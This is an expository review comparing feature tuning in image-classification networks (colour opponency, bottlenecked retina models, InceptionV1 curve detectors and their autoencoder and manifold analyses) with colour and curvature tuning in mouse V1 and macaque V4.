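AlexNet also has two separate processing streams in its early layers, because its designers had to split it between two graphics processors. In 32 of the 35 networks, colour and luminance filters were divided between the streams more than expected by chance, and in many the division was nearly complete. Flachot relates this to the partial separation of colour and luminance in the primate visual system. Networks with a cleaner division were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. But accuracy varied by less than half a per cent across the networks, so the separation does little for recognition, at least in AlexNet.

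### How many units respond to colour

Estimates of the share of colour-sensitive units vary widely, mostly because each survey defines sensitivity differently. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, counted a unit as colour-sensitive if its average activity changed significantly between colour and greyscale versions of images. They measured its preferred hue with images of one uniform colour. According to Flachot, fewer than 15 per cent of the units in any layer of AlexNet or VGG-19 met this criterion. He objects that the test images showed objects such as planes and sheep, whose colour does little to identify them, and that a uniform colour hardly excites a unit that detects colour edges.

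In 2018 Rafegas and Vanrell published a survey of another network, VGG-M. They collected the image patches that excited each unit most and scored the unit's colour selectivity by how closely those patches agreed in colour. By this measure, an average of 32 per cent of units were colour-selective. Early layers contained many units that responded to two roughly opposite hues, typically red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green. Units in higher layers mostly responded to a single hue.

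Rafegas and Vanrell called units with two opposite colours double-opponent, which Harris and colleagues dispute. Physiologists call a cell opponent only if some stimulus pushes its activity below the baseline. A unit that fires for both red and cyan may respond to the two without distinguishing them, and the images that activate it most strongly cannot show what inhibits it. "Double-opponent" therefore means something different in Rafegas and Vanrell's survey than in the V1 recordings. The shares, 32 per cent of the units in VGG-M and 30 per cent of the neurons in V1, are not comparable either, and their closeness is a coincidence.

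Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 more carefully. For each unit, they searched 1.2 million training images for the patch that excited it most. They divided the patch into segments by colour and changed the hue of one segment at a time, without changing the pattern of light and dark. This let them test the unit's colour preference on a shape it already responded to.

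The first layer of AlexNet and the fourth layer of the VGG networks contain many double-opponent units, with receptive fields about 10 pixels wide. The first-layer filters of the VGG networks are only three pixels wide and mostly prefer one hue across the whole field, like single-opponent cells. This may be because a double-opponent filter needs room for two colours side by side. Deeper units have up to three preferred hues in different segments, and some have two preferred hues within one segment, usually opposite to each other.

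The networks' early layers preferred a wide range of hues, and deeper layers concentrated increasingly on a single axis between blue and orange. In the macaque, preferred hues start on two axes and then spread out. The networks have single- and double-opponent units in roughly the expected order, but the progression of their preferred colours is almost reversed. Comparing only the appearance of first-layer filters would not reveal this difference.

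The networks recognised fewer images when hues were shifted by about 90 degrees than when all colour was removed. People are likewise slower to recognise scenes in the wrong colours than in black and white, but this is a similarity in behaviour, not direct evidence about single cells.

### What happens when the network has an optic nerve

None of these networks has an equivalent of the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than V1 has neurons. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) asked whether this bottleneck could explain why receptive fields are round in the retina and oriented in the cortex.

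They trained a network to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories. Its first two layers stood for the retina, and up to four further convolutional layers stood for the cortex. The first layer and each cortical layer had 32 channels, while the second layer, the retina's output, had between 1 and 32. For each channel, they calculated which faint pattern on a blank image would raise its activity fastest. When the noise is faint, this is mathematically equivalent to the white-noise mapping physiologists use, so they could compare the network's maps with the physiologists' fairly directly.

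Lindsey and colleagues varied the number of channels at the retina's output and trained ten networks from different starting weights for each design. With 32 channels, the second layer had mostly oriented receptive fields. With four, two or one, it developed fields with a centre and an opposing surround, and oriented fields appeared in the third layer instead. The result held for every number of cortical layers except zero. When they put a second narrow layer in the position of the geniculate nucleus, it also developed centres and surrounds. Oriented units tended to take input from rows of these centre-surround units, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for V1.

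Lindsey and colleagues then tested whether the round fields formed because the network had few channels, which correspond to cell types, or few units overall. They let every position in the model retina learn its own filter, which removed the limit on the number of types. Round fields still formed, some with bright centres and others with dark ones. This makes the result more convincing as an account of the eye, since the retina has 20 to 30 types of output cell. Experimenters cannot widen a monkey's optic nerve, so network experiments like this are one of the few ways to test such an explanation.

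Harris and colleagues repeated the greyscale experiment with colour photographs, using the same range of widths and depths, and trained 2,490 models in all. They classified units automatically using two sets of stimuli. A unit was spatially opponent if it responded more strongly to some grey gratings than to a black image, and less strongly to others. It was colour-opponent if the same was true for different hues at full saturation, and double-opponent if it met both criteria.

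In networks with the narrowest retinal output, nearly all units at that output were colour-opponent, and most of these were also spatially opponent. Most units in the next layer were not opponent. Networks with wide retinal outputs showed no such division between layers. Harris and colleagues also found a rise in opponent units in the second-to-last convolutional layer, regardless of that layer's position in the network. This rise has no obvious counterpart in the brain.

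The hue test would tend to miss a textbook double-opponent cell, because a cell with balanced halves gives almost no response to a uniform colour. An edge filter whose weights add up to slightly more red than green would pass, even if its edges had no colour contrast. Flachot also points out that the gratings were all achromatic. The experiment shows that a narrow passage encourages opponency to colour and to grey patterns, but not that the units labelled double-opponent compare neighbouring colours as V1 cells do.

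The most common colour axis in these networks ran between green and magenta. Green minus the average of red and blue corresponds to about 4.6M − 3.8L − 0.8S by the conversion given earlier. This axis opposes M to both L and S, so it mixes the two colour axes of the geniculate nucleus. Units excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red and green were closer to the primate pattern, much like a cell that compares S with L and M. They were most prominent in networks with a narrow output and many cortical layers, the design that most resembles a primate's visual system.

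Harris and colleagues ran further experiments to find out where opponency comes from:

- **Random weights.** Untrained networks had no opponent units. When random weights had the same average and spread as trained ones, some opponency appeared, but it did not differ between layers in the same way.
- **Shuffled colour channels.** The red, green and blue values of the training images swapped places at random. Most colour opponency disappeared and spatial opponency remained.
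- **Rotated hues.** All hues in the training images moved by 90 degrees. The main preferred colours jumped to the nearest extremes of the pixel system, while a smaller group that had preferred orange-red now preferred green, exactly 90 degrees away.
- **Another colour system.** The images used CIELAB coordinates, which already describe colour as green against red and blue against yellow. Opponent units formed in the same layers as before, but they now mostly preferred green or blue.
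- **House numbers.** Networks trained to read digits from street photographs, where colour hardly matters, developed far fewer colour-opponent units.

The control with random weights is weaker evidence than the control with shuffled colour channels. A unit whose output cannot go below zero can be inhibited only if it already responds to black. This requires a positive constant in its sum, which training may supply. With shuffled channels, the network still learned and formed edges, but could not benefit from a consistent difference between colours.

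In the hue rotation and CIELAB networks, most units aligned with the colour coordinates of the input images, while a smaller group followed the colours of the photographed objects. The primate equivalent of those coordinates is the cone system. If a network received cone signals, its preferred colour axes would probably shift towards them. Harris and colleagues make a similar comparison when they note that early opponency in primates follows the cones. This suggests that networks and primates share a tendency to compare input channels, but it is also a reason not to read much into which colours a particular network compares.

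The networks' small size and their training data limit this result. On ImageNet, opponency fell quickly as the passage widened, but the networks had learned the task poorly, reaching only 5 to 20 per cent accuracy. On a set of scene photographs with six categories, where accuracy reached 80 per cent, opponent units were plentiful, but the difference between layers appeared only with a single output channel. Most cameras also correct for the colour of the light before they save an image, so a network is trained on fewer reddish evening scenes than a monkey sees. It therefore gains less from learning to cancel the colour of the light, which is what makes double-opponent cells useful.

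### Colour opponency in mice

Mice can be used to test whether colour opponency depends on primate cones. They have two cone pigments, one sensitive to ultraviolet and the other to green, and their rods are also sensitive to green. The ultraviolet-sensitive cones mostly receive light from the sky, and the green-sensitive ones receive light from the ground.

In *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex* (2024), Franke, Cai and colleagues used calcium imaging to record about 3,300 V1 neurons in three awake mice. The mice watched a central disc and a surrounding ring, each flickering at random in ultraviolet and in green. For each neuron, they averaged the flicker just before its responses. They called a neuron colour-opponent if it preferred an increase in one colour and a decrease in the other.

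In the receptive field centre, 33.1 per cent of the neurons were colour-opponent, though the figure in the abstract is "more than a third". The surround responded mainly to changes in brightness. Opponency was strongest in the part of V1 that responds to the sky, where many neurons responded best to more green light and less ultraviolet. In a simple model, these neurons helped detect a dark object against a noisy daytime sky, which is how a bird of prey would appear to a mouse.

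These preferences do not seem to be fully formed in the eye. Franke and colleagues compared neurons' sensitivity to colour and to brightness, and found that colour accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in V1 receptive-field centres, against 12 per cent in those of retinal ganglion cells. The comparison is imperfect because the disc used to stimulate the V1 centres was 37.5 degrees wide, while the centres themselves averaged about 26 degrees. The V1 measurement could therefore have included part of the surround, which is a known source of opponency in the mouse retina. The journal's reviewers called the data solid but the evidence for some conclusions incomplete.

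Earlier studies had found very few colour-opponent neurons in mouse V1. Light levels may explain part of the disagreement with Franke and colleagues, who found that opponency dropped sharply in dimmer light, where cones contribute less. The measured share of opponent neurons therefore depends on the stimulus and brightness, much as the share of colour-sensitive units in a network depends on the test.

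The mouse data strengthen the case that opponency is a common solution, since it appears in an animal with two cone pigments as well as in primates with three. The particular colours compared differ between species, however. Ordinary photographs do not record ultraviolet, so no unit in a network trained on them could compare the same colours as these mouse neurons.

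## Curve detectors in vision networks

Edge and colour filters are in a network's first layer, where researchers can read much of their behaviour directly from their pixel weights. Curve detectors form several layers deeper, so researchers need experiments to find out what they respond to. They matter for the comparison with the brain because physiologists have recorded neurons in monkey area V4 that respond to curved outlines. The comparison is difficult because researchers no longer agree on what a curve detector is. The first studies described ten separate units, while the most recent one describes a single continuous structure spread across many units.

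### Ten units in the fifth layer

The fifth layer of InceptionV1, mixed3b, contains ten units that respond to curved lines and boundaries. Olah and colleagues report that these units prefer a radius of about 60 pixels but respond to a wide range of radii. The ten differ mainly in the direction the curve faces. A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, but an arch becomes a bowl, so a family of curve detectors has to cover the full 360 degrees. The units are unevenly spaced, rather than 36 degrees apart. There are two wide gaps on one side of the circle, where no unit responds strongly, and smaller gaps on the opposite side. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

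Olah and colleagues use the term "curve detector" narrowly. They exclude the network's units for circles, spirals and S-shapes, which take input from curve detectors, and its units for straight lines and sharp corners.

It is fairly easy to show that the photographs that strongly excite one of the ten units contain curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues defend four further claims. The first is that curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that tends to accompany them. The second is that the units respond to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. The third is that unrelated stimuli have no effect, with rare exceptions. The fourth is that the units together cover all orientations. The third claim is the hardest to defend, because it requires showing that other stimuli don't excite the units.

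### Tests with photographs

Feature visualization of these units produced a curve every time. When Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewards variety among the images, they still got only curves. A unit that responded about equally to two unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts, would probably have produced images of both.

The two sides of the curve in these pictures also have bright, opposite hues, because the units respond a little more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. Short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing and offer several explanations without choosing one. One is that many real curves, such as wheels and clock faces, have spokes or marks at right angles to the rim. Another is that combing may be a by-product of how the earlier layers build lines.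 For one neuron in macaque V4, a procedure similar to feature visualization produced a circle with lines protruding outwards, which they call weak evidence that combing occurs in brains too. If it does, combing would be stronger evidence of similarity than a shared preference for curves, because nobody would have gone looking for it.

For the photographs, Cammarata and colleagues focused on one of the ten, unit 379, because some of the work had to be done by hand. The unit fires in about 11 per cent of cases across the dataset, and strong responses are exponentially rarer than weak ones. They sorted images by the unit's value before the cutoff at zero, which shows how far a silent unit is from firing. Good curves gave strong responses and imperfect curves moderate ones, while straight lines and images without any arc gave values near zero. The most negative values came from curves facing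 more than 45 degrees away from the preferred direction, so these curves suppress the unit more than an image with no curve does.

Many of the images that excite unit 379 most show clocks. To check whether it detects clocks, Cammarata and colleagues used attribution, which divides a response among its causes. Before the cutoff, the unit's value is a weighted sum of activity in the fourth layer, so multiplying each earlier unit's activity by its weight gives its exact contribution. They used feature visualization to combine the contributions for each photograph into a single picture. For the clocks and the other images that strongly excite the unit, these pictures showed the curves.

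As a further check, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of response strength. He put each image into one of four groups: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, or curve facing more than 45 degrees away. The groups separated cleanly by response. Some images that excited the unit fell outside the two curve groups, but their attribution pictures often showed a faint arc that he had missed. After hundreds of curves he was seeing afterimages and could no longer judge the faint ones reliably. This explanation is plausible, but the attribution pictures come from units in the layer below, many of which respond to curves themselves, so the pictures may tend to contain arcs whether or not the image has a curve.

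The share of the unit's activity that comes from curves depends on the measure. Counting images makes the unit look like a poor curve detector, because even most images labelled as curves activate it weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors. If 1 per cent of a million weakly activating images were wrongly labelled as curves, the 10,000 false curves would far outnumber 1,000 genuine ones. They therefore prefer to weight each response by its size, which approximates its influence on later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's output. They call the measure conservative and attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They may be right, but the remaining 45 per cent could also include a weak secondary response, and the estimate comes from one unit and one labeller.

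### Tests with drawn curves

Photographs rarely contain clean curves, and their curves aren't labeled with radius or angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own stimuli and plotted each unit's response as a heat map, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other. The best drawings raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average.

Each heat map contains a triangle because a unit responds to nearly straight curves only within a narrow band of orientations, and the band widens as the curves get tighter. An arc 60 pixels long turns through about 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only about 14 degrees if its radius is 240. The tighter arc covers more directions, so some part of it matches the unit's preferred direction over a wider range of rotations.

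The triangles have ragged edges, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moves the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the units are fragile, and they report the same problem in the second layer's edge filters. An experimenter who can show an animal only a few dozen curves would probably miss such jumps, so a smooth tuning curve is weak evidence that a neuron is steadier than these units.

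Curve detectors respond weakly to straight lines, which are curves with infinite radius, in a narrow band of orientations. They might therefore respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. The responses formed two bands, one for each line, at the orientations where that line ran along the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, which is where the corner looked most like the curve. As they gradually rounded the corner, the strongest response rose with each step and the space between the bands filled in. Olah and colleagues had reported that lines and corners do not excite the units strongly, which still holds, but a comparison with neurons has to include the weak response.

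Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference. In the joint tuning test with rotated photographs, each unit had a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve.

### How the weights build a curve detector

The network builds its curve detectors from small edge segments, which the third layer combines into lines and very small curves. Some third-layer units respond to several concentric arcs at once, which Cammarata and colleagues believe helps later units tolerate a range of radii. Others respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, and contribute to combing later on. The fourth layer has proper curve detectors, but each also responds weakly to curves that face the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues call these weak responses echoes, and the detectors in the fifth layer don't have them.

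Each fourth-layer unit connects to a fifth-layer curve detector through a five-by-five grid of weights. For an arch detector, the grid from the fourth-layer arch unit has positive weights along an arch-shaped path, with small negative weights or zeros around it. A short arc along any part of this path therefore adds to the response. If the fourth-layer unit responds to curves tilted slightly to one side, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arch that better matches this tilt. Line units also excite the detector where their orientation matches the curve.

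The grid from the fourth-layer bowl unit has negative weights along the same path, which would explain why the echoes disappear. Suppose the earlier arch unit responds with 1 to an arch and 0.3 to a bowl, and the earlier bowl unit does the reverse. A later unit that adds the arch unit's response and subtracts half of the bowl unit's gives 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 for an arch. For a bowl it gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which the cutoff turns into 0.

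The same pattern of weights recurs across the family of curve detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart and found that the weights rotated with the detector. Training produced ten rotated copies of roughly one template, although nobody had designed the network to treat rotated shapes alike. The researchers chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family is probably less tidy. The description also simplifies the network. Each grid of weights is the product of two successive sets, a calculation that ignores a cutoff between them, and many smaller weights have no known role.

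Later units combine curves by the same method. A circle unit combines an arch at the top, a bowl at the bottom and matching curves at the sides. A unit that combines the same curves facing outwards detects what Olah and colleagues call an evolute. In the sixth layer, it becomes hard to tell curves from objects. Unit 406 first appeared to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. But in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues think of it as a detector of tilted circles.

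If this account of the weights is right, it should be enough to build a curve detector from scratch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, building a network by hand from the core ideas of the learned one. When they showed drawn curves to both networks, the hand-written units responded approximately as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had already reported that hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals.

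Neither description includes a measure of the agreement. The copy does show that the proposed method is sufficient to produce curve tuning, which looking at pictures could not establish. It is weaker evidence about the small weights the account leaves out, because drawn curves are the stimuli the account covers best. A rare second response in the learned units would be more likely to show up on photographs.

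### Curve detectors in other networks

All of this evidence comes from one network, trained in 2014. Cammarata and colleagues report that every vision model they had explored in detail contained curve detectors, but the published support consists mainly of Olah and colleagues' examples from four networks, which they called anecdotal. Cammarata and colleagues also report combing in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365.

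The researchers chose each example because it looked like a curve detector. A reader cannot tell from a few such pictures how many curve detectors a network has, whether they cover every orientation, how sharply they are tuned, or how many unconvincing candidates the researchers passed over. A proper comparison would run the same drawn curves through every network and count the units that meet a fixed criterion. Cammarata and colleagues had planned a separate publication on model comparison.

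Olah and colleagues came closer to a test when they trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, with half its units forced into sets of 16 rotated copies. They did not tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor, but it still formed curve detectors in the layer that corresponds to mixed3b. They describe this as a successful prediction, which is partly right. The design guaranteed that any curve detector would come with 15 rotated copies, so the informative result is that training produced the first one. The result also suggests that curve detectors do not depend on good classification performance.

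Testing networks with the stimuli physiologists use allows a more quantitative comparison with the visual cortex. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes units in an image-classification network that, when tested this way, fit a model of contour tuning in V4.

There is little evidence about curve detectors in newer designs. Fel and colleagues examined DINOv3, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and lets each patch draw information from all the others. They found structures that followed the lighting of a scene, the amount of cast shadow, and the difference between cabbage leaves and cauliflower florets. They did not report curves, but they studied the final layer, and InceptionV1's curve detectors are in early and middle layers, so this is almost no evidence about whether transformers have them. The obvious next step would be to run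 drawn curves through the early layers of a transformer.

### Filling the gaps between the ten units

The gaps in the InceptionV1 family are odd, since curves at those orientations are presumably just as useful for recognising objects. One explanation is that the network represents those curves with combinations of units. Olah and colleagues had allowed for this by defining a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units, which would also explain why some units respond to unrelated things.

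Sparse autoencoders look for such directions. They approximate a layer's activity at one position in the image as

activity ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f states how active that feature is. As in sparse coding, a penalty on activity keeps most of the f values at zero.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the first five layers, sampling ten positions from each ImageNet image. For the fifth layer, she used eight features per unit and trained only on the branch with five-by-five filters, which contains the curve detectors. She tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known units, while others filled several gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no unit did.

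The double-curve units looked like a case of superposition. Gorton found that one of them, unit 359, contributed mainly to three features. Two each responded to a single curve, and the third still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. This supports her interpretation, but it also shows that the set of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

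Gorton presents the work as a very early report with selected examples, not a systematic survey. She later trained an autoencoder on the whole fifth layer and measured how much of each feature lay in the five-by-five branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated there, but even the most concentrated features had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight in that branch. An autoencoder restricted to one branch will therefore miss some features, and a list of ten units gives an even less complete account of how the network represents curves.

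### From separate features to one manifold

Fel and colleagues, who include Nick Cammarata, argue that the units and the autoencoder features are both fragments of something simpler. They reason that orientation varies continuously, while an autoencoder has to represent it with separate directions. Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of a curve as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. An autoencoder with eight features spaced 45 degrees apart, and only one active at a time, would be up to 22.5 degrees off, so its approximation would miss the true point by up to sin 22.5°, or 38 per cent of the circle's radius. More features would reduce the error, but each would cover a narrower slice of the circle. The number of curve features would then depend on the size of the autoencoder and not on how many curve features the network has.

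Their alternative groups the directions into blocks. For each block, the method calculates one coordinate per direction and the length of the resulting vector. It keeps the few blocks with the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. Coordinates in the kept blocks can take any value, positive or negative. In the version that Fel and colleagues applied to curves, the directions within a block are at right angles to one another. A block's length shows whether the feature is present, and its coordinates show which variant it is. A block of two directions would reproduce every point on the circle exactly. Fel and colleagues call a continuous shape of this kind a manifold.

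Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the answer. Each data point was the sum of four shapes from a set of 128, half of them single directions and the rest curved shapes such as circles and spheres. A single block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of the matching shape, while a conventional autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. The test favoured the block method because the researchers generated the data by the process that the method assumes.

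One study of InceptionV1 used blocks of 16 directions, although a circle needs only two. One block was active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop, which the study split into harmonics, cycles that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first harmonic repeats once per turn and accounted for 59 per cent of the variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for an arch and a bowl, and accounted for 18 per cent. The third repeats every 120 degrees and accounted for 12 per cent.

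Since harmonics can describe any loop, including one distorted by noise, Fel and colleagues ran a control. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced everything else with random noise of the same strength. In the control, the second and third harmonics each accounted for about 0.04 per cent of the variance. Noise therefore doesn't explain the measured harmonics. But this is a weak test, because noise spreads its power over hundreds of harmonics, while any smooth pattern concentrates it in the first few.

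The ten bell-shaped tuning curves would produce higher harmonics too. Take a family of identical units, evenly spaced around the circle, and add up the variance of all their responses harmonic by harmonic. The share of each harmonic in the family is the same as its share in the tuning curve of a single unit. A unit with the shares that Fel and colleagues measured, and with its harmonics peaking together, would respond to orientation as

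0.77 cos θ + 0.43 cos 2θ + 0.35 cos 3θ

This response falls to zero about 54 degrees from the preferred direction and stays negative at all larger angles. With the first harmonic alone, it would reach zero only at 90 degrees, so the extra harmonics make the tuning narrower. This roughly agrees with the photographs, where unit 379 stayed near zero for some curves about 45 degrees away. "One manifold with three main harmonics" and "a ring of fairly narrow curve detectors" can both describe the same activity.

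Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why certain families of curve-detecting units repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360, an observation they credit to Olah and colleagues. The attribution seems loose, because Olah and colleagues wrote that some rotated families repeat at 180 degrees due to symmetry, which fits lines but not arcs, since an arc looks different after half a turn. The second harmonic could well explain the echoes in the third and fourth layers instead, even though the clean units in the fifth layer have none. For example, a response of cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ is 2.5 at the preferred orientation and 0.5 on the opposite side, with suppression in between.

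### One unit against one neuron

If the manifold view is right, a unit's preferred orientation depends partly on how training happened to divide up the circle of orientations. Another network, or a monkey's visual cortex, could represent the same circle with the divisions elsewhere. Finding a neuron with the same preferred curve as unit 379 would then be weak evidence that the two systems are alike, because any population that covers all orientations would contain one. It would be fairer to compare the whole family of units with a whole population of neurons.

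Physiologists could compare a population of cortical neurons with InceptionV1 in this way without an autoencoder. The variance in each harmonic adds up across cells, so they could estimate each harmonic's share from the tuning curves of a sample of the neurons, provided that they had tested curves in all directions. Fel and colleagues give shares of about 44, 26, 17 and 7 per cent for the first four harmonics of InceptionV1's raw responses, before the block method simplifies them.

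Single units are still worth studying. Fel and colleagues could rotate the axes within a block without changing anything, but the network applies its cutoff at zero to each unit separately, which gives the units' own axes a special status. Neurons are similar, since each cell has its own firing threshold and sends its own spikes. Fel and colleagues call the multiplicity of autoencoder features an artefact of the method, but the ten units came from ordinary training, and Cammarata and colleagues described their weights well enough to write working copies by hand.

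The evidence for the manifold is also of a different kind. Fel and colleagues describe their analyses as "purely statistical" up to the point where they changed a block's activity and watched the effect, which they did in an image generator, SDXL. A similar intervention in InceptionV1 could help to settle the question. Researchers could move the activity smoothly around the recovered circle, including through the gaps between the ten units, and see whether the circle and spiral units in the next layer respond as they would to a real curve at that orientation. If they did, later layers would be using the whole circle, and the gaps would matter only when studying units one at a time.

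The manifold in the fifth layer is also simpler than the code physiologists have found in V4, where neurons combine the curvature of a boundary with its position on the object. Fel and colleagues predict that their method would find a code like V4's in the network's deeper layers.

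## Curvature tuning in monkey area V4

The neurons that most resemble curve detectors are in V4. Pasupathy (2006) reports in *Neural basis of shape representation in the primate brain* that a V4 receptive field covers on average 16 times the area of a V1 receptive field at the same distance from the centre of gaze. Monkeys with V4 damage in both hemispheres have severe difficulty telling forms apart.

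By the early 1990s there was good evidence that some V4 neurons prefer patterns more complex than straight stripes. *Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex* compared ordinary striped gratings with gratings that formed rings, spokes or hyperbolas. Of 118 cells, 16 per cent responded significantly more to the unusual gratings and 8 per cent significantly more to the ordinary ones. Because gratings are repeating patterns, these results reveal little about how a neuron responds to the outline of an object.

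Experimenters cannot test a neuron with every possible outline. Pasupathy points out that a 10 by 10 patch of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while an experimenter can usually study one neuron in an awake monkey for an hour or two. She and Charles Connor therefore started from a hypothesis, taken from theories of shape perception, that V4 neurons represent an object by the angles and curves along its contour.

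### Angles and curves in isolation

In their first experiment, published in 1999, Pasupathy and Connor recorded the responses of 152 V4 neurons to 156 stimuli. Most stimuli were a single angle or curve in the middle of the receptive field, pointing in one of eight directions and spanning 45, 90 or 135 degrees. Each appeared as a convex shape with the colour inside the angle, a concave shape with the colour outside it, and an outline. The stimulus faded into the background beyond the receptive field, so it had no other sharp edges.

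About a third of the neurons had a single clear response peak, at one direction and one degree of sharpness. One cell fired up to 42 spikes per second for sharp convex angles pointing left or to the upper left, and much less for smooth curves or concave angles. Another preferred curves pointing right or to the lower right and did not respond to sharp angles. Tuning for single edges could not explain these responses, because many of the least effective stimuli contained the same edges as the most effective ones. It did explain the responses of other cells, including one that responded to almost any outline with an edge oriented near 75 degrees.

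Most cells responded best to convex or outline stimuli, and a majority preferred the sharpest angle.

### Closed shapes and the curvature–position formula

In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) moved from isolated angles to whole shapes. They built 366 stimuli by joining sharp points, convex curves and concave curves into closed silhouettes such as stars, teardrops and crescents, most of them shown at several rotations. Two macaques kept their eyes on a small dot while each silhouette appeared for half a second in a colour chosen to suit the neuron being recorded. They tested most neurons with the whole set five times.

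Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 neurons, chose 222 that responded to curves, angles or other complex shapes in quick tests, and completed at least three repetitions with 109 of those. They often skipped neurons that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. The experiment therefore describes how shape-selective V4 neurons behave, but it cannot show what share of V4 they make up.

None of the neurons preferred a single overall shape. One responded to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pointed shapes, provided that they had a sharp point at the lower left. Pasupathy and Connor captured this kind of preference by treating each silhouette as a list of four to eight boundary pieces. Each piece has a curvature, c, and an angular position, a, which is its direction from the shape's centre of mass (0° is right, 90° is the top and 180° is left). The predicted response is

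r = max over all pieces of [ k · exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²) ]

Here μc and μa are the neuron's preferred curvature and position, σc and σa set how far a piece can depart from them, and k is the height of the peak. The formula multiplies two Gaussians, so a piece must have roughly the right curvature and position. Because the formula takes the maximum over all pieces, only the best-matching piece determines the prediction.

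Curvature is the inverse of radius, which makes it infinite at a corner. Pasupathy and Connor therefore compressed the raw value C, measured in units of the receptive field's radius:

c = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.125C)) − 1

The rescaled curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point. The largest disc in the set had a radius three-quarters that of the receptive field, so its raw curvature C is 1.33 and its c is 0.08.

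For the cell that preferred a sharp point at the lower left, the best fit was μc = 1.0, σc = 0.42, μa = 229.6° and σa = 26.7°. One of the cell's most effective stimuli had three sharp points with a concave stretch between each pair. The table applies the formula to the six pieces of this stimulus, assuming that the two broad concavities lie midway between their neighbouring points.

| Piece of the outline | c | a | Curvature factor | Position factor | Product |
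|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, lower left | 1.0 | 225° | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Point, upper left | 1.0 | 135° | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Point, right | 1.0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Concavity, left | −0.3 | 180° | 0.008 | 0.178 | 0.001 |
| Concavity, bottom | −0.1 | 292.5° | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Concavity, top | −0.1 | 67.5° | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The prediction is 0.985k, close to the formula's maximum. Replacing the lower-left point with a medium curve (c = 0.75) lowers it to 0.83k, and a broad curve (c = 0.2) lowers it to 0.16k. Changing the other points does not affect the prediction.

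This cell's response to the lower-left point did depend on the neighbouring pieces, though. It was strong when the next piece counterclockwise was concave and much weaker when that piece was convex. Pasupathy and Connor added the curvatures of the two neighbouring pieces to the formula, which raised the correlation between predicted and measured responses from 0.70 to 0.82.

Over all 109 neurons, the median correlation was 0.46 for the basic formula and 0.57 with the neighbours. Models based on the orientation of edges, or on the direction in which the whole shape was longest, had medians between 0.21 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only 21 per cent of the variance, but an average of 42 per cent of the variance was noise because there were so few repetitions. The basic formula therefore captures an estimated third or slightly more of the explainable variance, and the version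 with neighbours captures about 55 per cent. Adding a second peak raised this to about 70 per cent. The second peak improved the fit significantly for 80 neurons, and was inhibitory for 29 of them. The formula thus describes what a neuron prefers most well, but does not fully account for its responses.

Pasupathy and Connor also had to show that responses depended on position relative to the object rather than on a sensitive spot in the receptive field. For 33 cells, they moved an effective and an ineffective shape around the receptive field, and the effective shape always gave the strongest response. Another difficulty was that nearly every projection in the silhouettes pointed straight out from the centre, so a neuron tuned for the direction of a point would look the same as one tuned for its position.

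They separated the two with teardrops, whose tips they turned and moved sideways. For 23 of 29 cells, the best sideways shift moved in the opposite direction to the tip's turn, which kept the tip in a similar place relative to the centre of the shape. The tip's position predicted the cells' responses with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for the sideways shift alone.

### Rebuilding a shape from the population

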